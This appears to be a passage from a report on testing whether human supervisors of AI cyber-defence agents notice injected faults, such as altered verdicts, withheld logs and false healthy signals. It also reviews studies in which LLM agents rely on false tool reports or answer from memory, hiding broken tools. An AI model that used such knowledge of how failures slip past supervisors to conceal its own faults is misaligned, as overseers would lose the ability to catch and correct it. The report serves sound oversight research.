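Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, proposed injecting physical faults into a prototype of the system. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, described any such test by four things the testers must choose: the faults, the activity that triggers them, the readings and the measures.

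Suppose a triage agent consults a staff list to judge whether a login looks normal, and testers replace the list with one that is three months old. This fault can affect the agent's verdict only when an alert concerns somebody who has joined or left since then. The testers' records include the agent's verdicts, what appeared on the supervisor's screen and when, which alerts the supervisor opened, and any report that something was wrong. The testers use these records to calculate measures such as the share of faults reported and the delay in reporting them.

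A defence system has too many possible faults for testers to inject them all. Benso and Di Carlo count them by multiplying the number of fault types by the number of places and the number of moments at which each could occur. A security operations centre with 10 fault types and 200 log sources would have 336,000 combinations in a week, counting each hour as one moment. Testers therefore take a sample, but if they sampled evenly, they would pick a meeting-room printer as often as the server that handles every login. Benso and Di Carlo advise testers to take account of how heavily the system uses each part and how often each fault occurs in practice.

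Some injected faults have no effect during a test, so supervisors have no chance to notice them. If testers inject 20 faults, four have no effect and supervisors report eight, then the supervisors caught eight of 16, or 50% rather than 40%. The other four may still be harmful later. A stale staff list that does nothing in a quiet week could cause dozens of wrong verdicts after a round of hiring.

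Arlat and colleagues also distinguish dormancy, the time before a fault has any effect, from latency, the time between its first effect and its detection. If testers swap the staff list on Monday, the agent gives its first wrong verdict on Thursday, and the supervisor reports it on Friday, dormancy is three days and latency is one day. It would be unfair to blame the supervisor for all four days unless the screen showed the list's date from the start.

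Their main measure, coverage, is the share of faults detected by time t:

C(t) = N(t)/n

Coverage at time t is N(t)/n, where n is the number of injected faults and N(t) is the number detected by time t. If supervisors report four of 16 active faults within a day and eight within a week, coverage is 25% after a day and 50% after a week. If the test ends then, nobody knows whether the supervisors would ever have noticed the other eight, so an average delay based only on the reported faults makes detection look faster than it is.

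### The fault-free comparison

Testers also run the system without the fault to find out what the fault changed. Tecnalia's *Sabotage* (2018), which describes a tool for testing simulated vehicles and robots, calls the fault-free version "golden" and compares the faulty version with it. This comparison is simple if the system always behaves the same way. *Beyond the golden run* shows that the comparison fails for some software, such as programs whose main control loop repeats at irregular intervals.

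Testers in a SOC face a similar difficulty, because traffic changes from day to day and a language model can give different answers to the same alert. They therefore have to compare many runs with the fault to many runs without it. Suppose an agent wrongly closes 5 of 100 test alerts in normal operation and 30 of 100 with an injected fault. The fault caused about 25 of the 30 errors, but the testers may not be able to tell which ones. A supervisor who reports one of the other errors has found a real mistake but not the injected fault.

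The equipment that injects faults can itself disturb the system. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, checked for this by running their agents without the injector, with an injector that passed everything through unchanged, and with faults. Results did not differ significantly between the first two conditions. In a test of supervisors, shifts with the equipment in place but no faults would allow the same check and supply the false-alarm rate needed to calculate d′.

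Before the test, it is also worth checking that supervisors can spot the fault when they look for it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on a faulty task only if the agent had first solved the same task without the fault. Similarly, testers in a SOC could show a few supervisors the evidence and ask whether anything is wrong. If the supervisors can't tell even when asked, the test needs a clearer fault or the SOC needs a better display.

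### Six places to inject a fault

Testers can alter what the defence system receives, what it decides, what it does, what it reports, how healthy it appears or how staff have configured it. The table gives an example of each.

| Injection point | What the testers alter | Real failure it imitates | What the supervisor could see | How the testers reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Withhold or delay one source's log entries on their way to the agent | Expired certificate, broken log collector | Fewer entries than usual, searches that return nothing | Restore the feed, supply the missing entries and have the agent redo its verdicts |
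| Verdict | Change "malicious" to "harmless" on chosen test alerts | Missed attack | A closed alert whose evidence contradicts the verdict | Restore the original verdicts and reopen the alerts |
| Action | Hold back the isolation of a test machine but record it as done | Action that never took effect | New traffic from an "isolated" machine | Correct the record and release or isolate the machine |
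| Report to the supervisor | Leave an entry off the incident page or change it | Suppressed notification, display error | A page that disagrees with the underlying log | Restore the entry and inform the supervisor |
| Health signal | Show a stopped component as healthy | Failed watchdog, frozen dashboard | A status light that stays green while output stops | Reconnect the real signal |
| Configuration | Add an exemption that is too broad | Mistaken change, drift, tampering | An entry in the change log, a slow rise in closed alerts | Restore the saved settings and recheck alerts closed in the meantime |

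Mistakes look most natural when the fault is in the input data, because the agent makes them itself. This method is also the least predictable, since the agent may still reach the right verdict. Altering the verdict guarantees a mistake, but the testers also have to supply a believable explanation for it, as Bono did.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI agents in general. Its injector sits between an agent and whatever the agent uses, and one of its faults overrides the verdict of a guardrail, a check that should stop unsafe steps. The researchers list in advance what traces each type of fault should leave in the records and how hard it should be to diagnose. The injector records each fault in a separate file. Testers in a SOC need the same separation, or a supervisor could find the injector's record of the fault in the ordinary logs.

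Holding back an action is a fair test only if the supervisor can discover that it was held back. He and colleagues accepted a fault into their benchmark only after finding a sequence of normal steps, within the agent's own permissions, that would reveal the fault before the agent relied on it. A SOC could adopt the same rule. If the only proof that a laptop is still connected is in a firewall log that the supervisor isn't allowed to open, a miss should be attributed to the access rights.

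A false healthy signal does no damage by itself, so testers would pair it with another fault, such as lost input, to see whether the supervisor checks anything besides that signal. A changed configuration normally creates an entry in the change log. It is fair for the supervisor to use that entry to find the fault if real changes create one too, but if the entry carries the name of the person who runs the tests, it reveals that the fault is a test.

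The effects of a fault remain after testers remove it. If testers teach the agent to trust a company's invitations and delete that lesson a week later, every alert the agent closed because of the lesson stays closed. Testers therefore need a list of everything the system handled while the fault was active, and somebody has to go through it.

### Live system, replayed copy or altered display

Engineers disagree about whether to inject faults into systems that customers depend on. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of the practice in software development, found several authors who prefer a controlled test environment and others who want to use the live system as long as they can control the fault. Benso and Di Carlo describe the same trade-off in hardware. Faults in the real device are realistic but expensive to produce, while simulation is cheaper but its results are only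 as reliable as its model.

In a live SOC, supervisors have their usual workload and tools, and no reason to expect a fault. But testers can't recreate a day's events, so they can't show two supervisors the same failure under the same conditions. The organisation may also miss a real attack while the fault is active.

A replay solves both problems. Testers record a day's logs, feed them to two copies of the defence system, one with a fault and one without, and randomly assign each supervisor to one copy. Tsegai and colleagues replayed logs in this way to test agents. Human supervisors, however, know that they are taking part in an exercise and will probably look harder. They also can't make some of their usual checks, such as phoning a laptop's owner about a login from last March or inspecting the laptop as it was then.

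Altering only the display takes the least work and is the easiest change to undo, since the defence system goes on protecting the network. This method imitates a display error well, but it may not convincingly imitate a deeper fault, because a supervisor who looks behind the display will find everything in order. For example, the screen might show an alert as closed when the agent in fact escalated it. A supervisor who looks only at the screen would see a missed attack. A more careful one would open the agent's own log, find the correct verdict and might decide that there is no problem, and would then score worse on the test for having checked more thoroughly.

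Testers can avoid much of the risk to real users by confining faults to test machines and test accounts. If the screen lists a test laptop as isolated when it is not, the firewall log contradicts the screen just as it would in a real failure. Testers can also alter verdicts only for messages sent to five test mailboxes. Supervisors then work a normal shift on a system that still protects everybody else. However, they may learn to recognise the five mailboxes, and faults this small cannot imitate the loss of an entire log source.

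An organisation that uses replays for most of its tests can check the results by running a few of the same faults live. Tecnalia similarly suggests that engineers could compare results from simulated cars with those from physical model cars.

### Security chaos engineering

The best-known way of injecting faults into live systems comes from Netflix. After the company moved to Amazon's cloud, its virtual machines sometimes disappeared without warning. Its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down machines at random during business hours, which forced every team to build services that could survive the loss. The practice became known as chaos engineering. O'Reilly's *Experimenting with Failure* applies it to security, where a failure means that a protective measure doesn't work, such as when a system still accepts an access key after someone has revoked it.

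An early tool for injecting faults was ChaoSlingr, which *From Lemons to Peaches* (2023) dates to 2017. Aaron Rinehart developed it at UnitedHealth Group, an American healthcare company, and described its main experiment in a conference talk, *Cyber Chaos Engineering* (Rinehart and Lavezzo, 2021). One part of the program picks a target, another makes the change, and a third tracks the change and reports it in the staff's chat channel.

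An experiment begins with the normal state, which *Chaos Engineering* (2024), a review of the field, describes as a baseline for recognising anything unusual. In Rinehart's experiment, the baseline was a set of rules that specified which network ports (numbered entry points) were open on a group of cloud machines. The next step is a hypothesis in the form "if X happens, Y should follow". Rinehart's team expected that if somebody opened an unauthorised port, the firewall would immediately detect and block it. They were confident of this because companies had been dealing with badly configured ports for about 30 years.

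The fault should be the smallest one that can disprove the hypothesis. Opening one unauthorised port was enough, and it required no malicious software or break-in. The team then observed what each tool and the SOC did. Finally, testers restore the system by closing the port, if no tool has done so, and confirming that the rules match the baseline.

The firewall caught the change only about 60% of the time, because its settings had come to differ between the company's commercial and non-commercial systems. A cheap configuration tool from the cloud provider caught it nearly every time. Both tools produced good log data and an alert reached the SOC, but the analysts could not tell which account or machine it came from. Tracing the address could take up to half an hour, or two hours if the network had translated it into another one. The team fixed this by adding the missing details to the alert.

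Rinehart reported these results himself, without giving the number of trials, after co-founding a company built around chaos engineering. His claim that he has never seen an experiment turn out as expected the first time deserves some caution for the same reason. Still, the experiment exposed an existing weakness in the firewall that apparently nobody at the company had known about.

### Why a tool's response is not a supervisor's detection

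These experiments usually measure whether a tool blocked the change, whether it created usable log entries, and whether and how quickly an alert appeared. David Lavezzo, who gave the talk with Rinehart and ran such experiments at the bank Capital One, recommended launching the same harmless attacks at the same time every day. If an alert that normally arrives at 08:00 arrives at 08:30, something has changed in the logging. This schedule works well for monitoring tools but not for testing people, because they would soon learn when to expect the alert.

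These measurements cover only the first two of the five steps between a failure and a useful intervention, which end when the trace reaches a screen. The ChaoSlingr alert would have counted as a success for the tools, but the analysts who received it could not act on it without a search.

An open port is also a problem in the network, which the defence tools are supposed to report. When the defence system itself fails, there may be no alert. To turn the ChaoSlingr experiment into a test of supervisors, the testers would have to measure how long somebody took to notice that the firewall was missing four changes in ten.

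*5 reasons chaos engineering is indispensable to the CISO*, an article for heads of security, proposes testing whether staff would immediately detect that one small service within a critical application had stopped logging, and restore the logs within 30 minutes. According to the article, they probably would not, because most organisations watch only the total volume of logs. In an interview with Software Engineering Radio, Rinehart said that an engineer at Pinterest had tried switching off logging in this way. His remarks suggest that her colleagues did not notice at once, although they had expected to. The article also proposes using such injected incidents to compare teams and to follow one team over time. This would measure people as well as tools, provided that testers record when a person first reports the fault, separately from any alarm.

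### Fault injection for language-model agents

Researchers have recently begun injecting faults into the tools that language-model agents use. Iannillo and colleagues placed their injector between agents and tools that communicate through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. The injector could alter a few characters in a tool's answer, replace words, return the wrong type of data, return an error message, delay the answer or never answer. They gave 25 tasks to two language models, each running in three different agent programs, and repeated each combination three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs.

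The faults lowered the average score for completing the task from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but the share of runs that reached an end fell only from about 98% to 93%. That should worry a supervisor, because a dashboard that counted finished runs would have shown only a small dip while the quality of the work fell by 60%.

In 27 of the 450 runs with faults, the agent gave a plausible answer without relying on its tools. One agent converted measurements from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the request. Faults were not the main cause, since the same thing happened in 21 of the fault-free runs. Such answers would still make a fault harder to notice, because an agent that doesn't use a broken tool shows no sign that the tool is broken.

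The model with 120 billion parameters held up no better than the one with 20 billion. Both were small open models, so the result may not apply to the strongest current models. The scores measure how well the agent completed the task, so an agent that reported a broken tool may also have scored badly.

Agents seem to cope much better with faults they can recognise. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents against twelve faults in the answers their tools returned. The agents passed about nine in ten tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only about half of those in which it returned bad data. In *SherAgent* (2026), an agent investigated attacks using logs with gaps. It succeeded 94% of the time when a link between two events was missing and 78% of the time when a whole item, such as a program or file, was missing.

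He and colleagues looked more closely at what an agent could have known, running 1,191 tests in simulated airline and retail customer service. In one type of fault, the agent asked a tool to change a flight reservation, and the tool reported success without making the change. The agent could discover this by reading the reservation again.

In the main set of 141 such runs, the agent relied on the false report in 101, or 72%. In 57 runs, the agent saw the unchanged reservation before it told the customer anything, and it relied on the false report in 17, or 30%. In the other 84, it saw the reservation too late or never, and it relied on the false report every time. Models differed widely in how often they reread the reservation in time. One did so in all 29 of its runs, and another in none of its 30.

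Small features of the interface also changed the result. In a separate comparison of 115 pairs of runs, He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation again. Without the cue, agents reread the reservation in 18 runs instead of 61, and relied on the false report in all 115 runs instead of 76.

None of these experiments had a human supervisor, but the last one suggests how to record a test that does. A single miss rate would combine supervisors who never opened the contradictory evidence, perhaps out of complacency, with those who opened it and still believed the system, which is automation bias. Telling the two groups apart requires a record of what each person saw before deciding.

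### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Testers are tempted to inject whatever faults are easiest to produce. Benso and Di Carlo give the example of flipping a single bit in memory. Radiation, for instance, can cause such flips, but they also became the standard injected fault because they are so simple to produce. Faults that come and go, or that persist, are harder to inject, and few researchers had presented convincing results for them. In a SOC, the easy fault to inject is stopping a log source completely. A source that loses a tenth of its entries takes more work to imitate and is harder to notice. *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016) treats resemblance to real faults as one of the main aims in developing the method.

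Iannillo and colleagues based their faults on real reports. They collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public software projects and had a language model classify them. Two researchers checked a sample of 117 and agreed closely. Of 13,824 usable failures, 71% were error messages, 19% were wrong or unusable answers with no error message, and 10% were delays or missing answers. About 91% persisted until somebody fixed them.

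Basing injected faults on failure reports is better than guesswork, but people report only the failures they notice, and a subtly wrong answer is easier to overlook than an error message. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that such reports overrepresent persistent, reproducible failures, and they call their mixture of faults a stress test rather than an estimate of real failure rates. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults their injector produced were intermittent, too few to study. They also left out attackers, who would choose the fault that the supervisor is least likely to see.

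The mixture of faults can change a test's result even if the supervisors perform the same. Suppose they notice 90% of error messages, 60% of delays and 20% of silent wrong answers. With the mixture above, they would notice about 74% of all faults. If silent wrong answers were five times as common as in the reports, the same supervisors would notice about 50%. No published count gives the true mixture for autonomous cyber-defence systems, so testers should report the result for each type of fault separately.

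Injected faults can also be unrealistically sudden and isolated. Drift builds up over months, whereas a tester's fault usually starts at full strength. Real faults also tend to occur alongside other problems, as Microsoft's logging failure did. A supervisor who learns to recognise sudden, isolated faults may score well in tests but still miss real faults.

Testers can check whether injected faults resemble real ones by collecting the records of 20 real failures and 20 injected ones, removing the dates, and asking analysts who will not take part in the test to tell them apart. An analyst who guessed would get about 20 of the 40 right, and would get 26 or more only about 4% of the time. If several analysts do that well, the injected faults contain some clue that the real ones lack, and the testers can ask the analysts what it was.

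## How to measure whether supervisors notice

Once analysts can no longer tell injected faults from real ones, testers can try the faults on supervisors. Suppose a company that monitors networks for several clients has 20 supervisors, who each work eight-hour shifts watching a phishing triage agent and handling the alerts it escalates. Over a month, testers observe five of each supervisor's shifts and inject only one fault, in one of those shifts. Before they start, they write down what a supervisor has to do to count as having noticed, so that they aren't tempted to loosen the definition after seeing the results.

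### What counts as noticing

At 10:10 on one of these shifts, the testers start changing some of the agent's verdicts on test emails from "malicious" to "harmless". The agent closes the alert for the first of these emails at 10:40. The supervisor opens the closed alert at 11:30 and has doubts about it. At 11:50 she tells the shift lead that the agent seems to be closing real phishing emails. By 13:00 she has worked out that the verdicts on her screen differ from those in the agent's own log, and at 13:20 an administrator pauses the agent at her request. The failure began at 10:40, so the detection delay is 50 minutes if noticing means suspecting, 70 if it means reporting, 140 if it means diagnosing and 160 if it means intervening.

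Noticing a failure starts with suspicion, which testers can't observe. An opened alert shows only that the supervisor looked, and supervisors questioned later may remember doubts they never had. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a silent defect. They recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and how confident they felt. Participants were often highly confident while missing the defect. Some made only general checks, and others misread the evidence of the defect. The participants were programming rather than watching for attacks, but the result suggests that neither confidence nor activity is a good substitute for a report that something is wrong.

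A report is the best main measure because it happens at a definite time and involves other people. The other times are still worth recording. For example, if 16 supervisors report the fault but only nine get the agent paused in time, training them to spot faults will help less than giving them the right to pause the agent.

The definition also has to cover borderline cases. If a supervisor corrects one wrong verdict without telling anybody, the testers would not count this as a report, because the agent is still failing. If a supervisor reports a real defect that the testers did not inject, they would record it separately, as neither a hit nor a false alarm.

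Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *HIFuzz*, when they tested how a drone system copes with pilots' mistakes. Four reviewers graded 29 tests as acceptable or problematic, and at first they agreed on only 17. In one disputed type of test, the pilot pressed the switch that should stop the motors. One drone landed at once, another flew back to its launch point, and a third resisted the command and crashed. The reviewers eventually counted the second result as a problem too, because the switch should have stopped the motors. In a SOC, the people who grade the reports should also not know which shifts contained a fault.

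### Time limit, fault types and timing

The time limit for noticing a fault should depend on how soon the harm occurs. In *Human-Hardware-in-the-Loop simulations for systemic resilience assessment in cyber-socio-technical systems*, Simone, Bortolini and colleagues gave operators false sensor readings at an experimental plant that uses water and air to imitate oil and gas extraction. In one scenario, a false low pressure reading made the automatic controller close a valve, which raised the real pressure. When novices took more than about 350 seconds to notice, the plant's output dropped and it became much harder to control. Novices averaged 289 seconds, but the slowest took 392. Testers should therefore report the share of faults noticed in time as well as the average delay.

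For the triage agent, the company might decide that it can usually contain a stolen account within four hours of the agent closing the attacker's email. The limit would then be four hours from the first wrong closure. The testers time each fault to make the failure begin in the first half of the shift, so that every supervisor has the full four hours.

The testers randomly assign each of four types of fault to five supervisors. They withhold login records from the agent, change its verdicts, add an exemption that is too broad, or stop the agent while its status light stays green. They also randomly choose which of the five shifts contains the fault and when it begins, since supervisors would soon learn a fixed schedule. Using different faults limits the damage from gossip, because a supervisor who hears about a colleague's missing login records learns that tests are going on but probably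 faces a different fault.

Testers should keep the supervisors' workload normal, because participants in the flight simulations caught failures efficiently when they only had to watch the gauges. If the testers cancel every test that falls on a busy day, their result will apply only to quiet days. They should at least record how many alerts each supervisor handled and report how many tests they cancelled.

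### Why a test needs shifts without faults

Without fault-free shifts, a supervisor who complains about the agent every morning would appear to notice every fault.

A simulation in *Cyber Situation Awareness* (Dutt, Ahn and Gonzalez, 2013) shows how misleading a test can be without such shifts. It modelled an analyst reading sequences of 25 network events, eight of which belonged to an attack. The model compared each event with similar ones in its memory and declared an attack once it had classified enough events as threats. It declared an attack in 97% of runs when its memory held mostly past threats, compared with 17% when its memory held mostly harmless events.

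But every sequence contained an attack, so declaring one always counted as correct. When the eight threats came at the end of the sequence, the models with threat-filled memories declared an attack after an average of fewer than one threat. They had mostly raised false alarms that happened to come before a real attack.

In the company's test, a report counts as a hit if it comes within four hours of the failure starting. For a fair comparison, the testers pick an imaginary start time on each of the 80 fault-free shifts and count any report of a malfunction in the next four hours as a false alarm. If supervisors report 16 of the 20 real failures and raise false alarms in four of the 80 fault-free periods, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, which gives the d′ of 2.49 from the earlier example. If they raised false alarms in 40 of the 80 periods, d′ would be only 0.84, and many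 of the 16 hits would probably be luck.

Even if supervisors raised no false alarms in 80 fault-free periods, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7% of periods. At that rate, a supervisor who works 220 shifts a year, or 440 four-hour periods, would raise about 16 false alarms annually.

### Faults that nobody reports

Four of the 20 supervisors reported nothing within the four hours. The testers know only that their delays were longer than that, and statisticians call such observations censored. The testers therefore cannot calculate the average delay, but they can still find the median because it is halfway between the tenth and eleventh shortest delays, both of which they know.

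Censoring becomes harder to handle when some tests end early. Suppose that in a second round of tests, the testers have to stop two of the 20 after one hour because a real attack has begun, and neither supervisor has reported anything yet. Counting both as misses would be unfair, but leaving them out would discard the fact that both faults went unnoticed for an hour. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to analyse survival times, keeps each test in the calculation until it ends:

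S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here S(t) is the estimated share of faults still unreported at time t, nᵢ is the number of tests still running with their fault unreported at the start of hour i, and dᵢ is the number of faults supervisors report during that hour.

| Hour | Tests running, fault unreported | Reports during the hour | Tests stopped at the end | Estimated share still unreported |
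|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6 | 2 | 14/20 = 70% |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 70% × 8/12 = 47% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 47% × 5/8 = 29% |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 29% × 3/5 = 17.5% |

The estimated detection rate within four hours is 82.5%. Counting the two stopped tests as misses would have given 75%.

The method assumes that tests that end early are no different from the others. At the experimental plant, an automatic shutdown stopped the equipment whenever conditions became dangerous, which would tend to happen when an operator was slow to react. Treating such runs as random interruptions would make detection look faster than it was. Simone and colleagues used a computer model to fill in the plant's missing readings, but the model cannot show when the operator would have noticed. A SOC has the same problem if testers stop a test because the fault is doing too much harm, so they should count such a test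 as a miss.

### Announced and blind tests

In an announced test, supervisors know a fault is coming and look for it. The result shows whether the evidence of the fault is clear enough and whether they can recognise it. In a blind test, supervisors do not know when a fault will occur or what it will be, so the result also depends on whether they look without a prompt. The company can tell staff that it will run some tests during the year and still keep each one blind.

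Comparing the two results helps to show whether supervisors miss faults because they don't look or because they don't recognise what they see. If they report 95% of faults in an announced test and 80% in a blind one, and recognise faults equally well in both, then about 84% of them looked in the blind test (0.80/0.95). The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because people who expect a fault also report on weaker evidence. If both tests gave 50%, reminders to check more often would achieve little, and the company would do better to improve the display.

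If the same supervisors take both tests, the blind one has to come first, because after an announced test they know which types of fault the testers use and have practised finding them. Dividing the supervisors at random between the two tests avoids this problem, though each group is then only half as large.

### From simulated people to live work

It makes sense to try a test in cheaper settings before running it on live shifts. Chambers and colleagues worked in three stages. Their research followed an incident in which a drone climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400 feet, partly because its pilot had set the throttle wrongly and did not intervene in time.

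In the first stage, a program took the pilot's place in a flight simulator. The researchers ran 700 tests, a small sample of the roughly 160,000 possible combinations of wind, flight mode, throttle position and other settings. This was fast and safe, but they had to imagine how a real pilot would have reacted. They sorted the results into nine groups and picked 29 tests for the second stage, in which two members of the team flew the simulated drone with a real controller. Nineteen of the 29 were problematic. In some, the autopilot ignored the pilot's command and the two competed for control, which the researchers had not foreseen.

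Before a test could move to the third stage, a real flight, the team had to assess its dangers and fix the problems it had revealed. Only one test had reached that stage, and it confirmed that a fix worked. Real flights can reveal faults that simulation does not. One fault in the team's drones had appeared in about one in seven real take-offs but never in simulation. A single flight would probably not reveal such a fault, and the team would need 20 take-offs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

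These tests injected pilots' mistakes rather than system faults, and a phone app told the pilots what to do and when. The tests therefore don't measure how often people notice system failures, but a SOC could use the same sequence of stages.

Testers could use simulated supervisors to check their equipment and analysis before taking up real supervisors' time. Dutt and colleagues ran their model 500 times in each of eight conditions, which would be impossible with real analysts. They acknowledged that the model's predictions needed checking against human data. A simulated supervisor notices whatever its programmer assumed it would notice, so it cannot show how often supervisors in a real SOC would detect failures.

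A simulation might have missed some of the operators' behaviour at the experimental plant. All eight operators had engineering backgrounds. Simone and colleagues classed the three who had worked at the plant for more than a year as experts and the other five as novices. Experts took an average of 262 seconds to notice a false reading of the water level in a tank, and novices took 434. For a false pressure reading, the averages were 238 and 289 seconds. Both groups repaired the fault equally quickly once they had noticed it. Experts were often faster to notice because they combined clues that did not appear on the operator's panel, such as slight changes in noise. A test that gave people only the panel would have hidden this advantage.

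The operators wore 17 motion sensors, so they knew that researchers were studying them. The researchers inferred what each operator was doing from where the operator stood, which they admitted was a simplification because a person can hear an alarm or think about a reading from anywhere in the room. A time-stamped report would have been more precise.

The equivalent for a SOC is a practice network with its own mail server, login service and laptops, defended by a copy of the real agent. Testers can let a fault develop fully there, and supervisors can inspect a suspicious laptop, which they cannot do in a replay of old logs. But supervisors know that both are exercises, so only live work shows whether they will check an agent that has worked without trouble for months.

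### How many faults a test needs

If supervisors report 16 of 20 faults, their detection rate is 80%, but 20 faults are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The exact 95% interval runs from about 56% to 94%. Supervisors would report 16 or more faults only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 56%, and 16 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 94%. The result is therefore compatible with supervisors missing anywhere from about one in 17 faults to nearly half of them.

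The results for each type of fault are less certain still. Suppose supervisors reported all five faults of each of three types, but only one of the five in which the testers changed the agent's verdicts. The interval for five out of five is 48% to 100%, and the interval for one out of five is about 1% to 72%. But if all four types were equally easy to notice, the four misses would all fall on a single type only about 0.4% of the time. The company could therefore conclude that changed verdicts are harder to notice, but it wouldn't know how much harder.

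It takes far more faults to show that supervisors are very good. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that they notice more than 95% of faults. If their true rate were exactly 95%, the chance that they would miss none of n faults would be 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 faults and 4.8% for 59, so the company needs at least 59 faults to bring the chance below 5%. The table shows the number of faults needed for this target and two easier ones.

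| Rate to exceed | Faults needed with no miss | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

The company has to choose a column before the test starts. If it plans for 59 faults, sees one miss and then adds 34 more faults, it gives itself two chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

A plan that allows no misses also fails many good teams. Supervisors who notice 99% of faults would pass a test of 59 faults with no misses allowed only about 55% of the time. Their chance of passing would rise to about 76% with 93 faults and one miss allowed, and to about 87% with 124 faults and two misses allowed.

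### Several faults for the same supervisor

These calculations assume that the faults are independent, which is roughly true if each supervisor faces only one fault. But the most common SOC team size is two to ten people, so most SOCs could not find 59 different supervisors. They would have to test the same people repeatedly, which yields less information.

Suppose ten supervisors face six faults each, and five of them notice every fault while the other five notice none. If the testers treat this as 30 detections in 60 independent results, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 37% to 63%. But each supervisor responded the same way to all six faults, so the last five added no information. The testers have only ten independent results, and the interval runs from 19% to 81%.

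Real people are less consistent, so each extra fault adds something. A common approximation for the effective number of independent faults is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where n is the total number of faults, m is the number per supervisor and ρ measures how similar one person's results are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different people, and 1 if they are always the same. With 60 faults, six per supervisor and a ρ of 0.3, the effective number is 24. Sixty faults without a miss would then show only that the detection rate is above about 88%, rather than 95%. A test with no misses also gives the testers no way to estimate ρ, so they would have to take it from earlier tests or assume a cautious value.

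The plant simulation shows what can happen when researchers overlook this. Simone and colleagues recorded eight people, used a computer to make 500 random combinations of the recordings, and compared experts with novices across those combinations. For the water-level scenario, they reported that a difference in detection time as large as theirs would arise by chance with a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁰. But with three experts and five novices, there are only 56 possible sets of ranks the experts could occupy. Even if every expert beat every novice, a two-sided test that compares their ranks could give a probability no lower than 2 in 56, or about 3.6%. The experts may well be faster, but the evidence comes from only eight people, and drawing more combinations from their recordings would make the published figure even smaller without adding any operators.

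### How testing changes what it measures

The earlier example, in which a system really fails twice a year and testers inject one fault every week, shows how much frequent tests could change supervisors' behaviour. If each failure lasts four hours, the system is failing in about 0.1% of all hours without the tests and about 2.5% with them. An ideal supervisor with a d′ of 2.49 who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad would catch failures in 6% of failing hours at the lower rate and 41% at the higher one. The whole increase would come from a greater willingness to report, which would also raise false alarms from fewer than one a year to about 28.

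Supervisors would also have reason to check more often. Under the square-root rule for the best interval between checks, 54 equally harmful failures a year instead of two would justify about five times as many checks. Noticing a failure can also prompt people to check more. When Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI systems, one recalled that a made-up citation "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things.

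*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes planting varied errors so that human reviewers stay vigilant. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes periodic compulsory reviews so that operators of a cyber-defence tool do not start approving everything. Testing supervisors may also make them more vigilant, so a company that tests intensively for a month and then stops will probably get a score that overstates how often they notice failures during the rest of the year.

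The company can reduce this distortion by estimating the normal detection rate from only the first test fault each supervisor faces. At that point no supervisor has learned from a previous test, and each result comes from a different person. The company can still use later faults to check whether training or a new display has helped.

The company could also measure the effect of testing directly by randomly assigning ten supervisors to be tested with one fault a week and ten with one every three months, then giving both groups the same new type of fault after six months. With groups this small, only a very large effect would show up. Even if nine supervisors in the weekly group and four in the other reported the fault, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time.

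### Experiments on security staff

Bono's experiment on Microsoft's phishing triage agent comes closest to a direct test of this kind. Each of the 56 analysts who saw the agent's verdicts faced only one attack that the agent had called harmless, so the results are independent. Of these analysts, 46% missed the attack, with an uncertainty interval of roughly 33% to 60%.

The experiment did not test whether analysts would notice the agent malfunctioning. They could not report a fault in it, so there was no detection delay to measure. Bono called one of the other groups "Blind", but only because its members did not know that an agent had sorted their emails. To test the analysts as supervisors, he would have had to let them choose which closed emails to open, if any.

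There is much less evidence from working SOCs. When Banstola and colleagues tested their AI assistant in a university SOC, analysts and the assistant disagreed on seven alerts. Only one disagreement involved a clear mistake by the assistant, which reported that a computer was infected with malware mentioned only in the alert's background reading. The analyst caught it, and the researchers took this as a sign that analysts had stayed vigilant. But with one catch in one opportunity, the exact 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. In all seven disagreements, the assistant said "malicious" and the analyst said "harmless", so none shows an analyst catching an attack that the assistant had dismissed. The verdicts matched on another 72 alerts, which would include any mistakes that analysts and the assistant shared.

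None of these studies injected a fault into a defence agent during ordinary shifts and timed how long its professional supervisors took to report it. One likely reason is that security staff are hard to recruit. Dutt and colleagues simulated their defenders partly because real ones were too much in demand to take part in laboratory experiments. The 52 participants in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) were volunteers recruited through computing mailing lists, a university's security office and two security courses. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a study of alert triage with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners, but defers it because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval.

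## What airports, railways and phishing tests have shown

Security operations centres (SOCs) have little experience of testing supervisors at work, but other organisations test people's attention during ordinary shifts. Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, companies send fake phishing emails to their own staff, and railways make train drivers confirm at intervals that they are alert. Some of these tests have produced far larger samples than any from a SOC. One European airport recorded 1.2 million responses to its pictures in four years.

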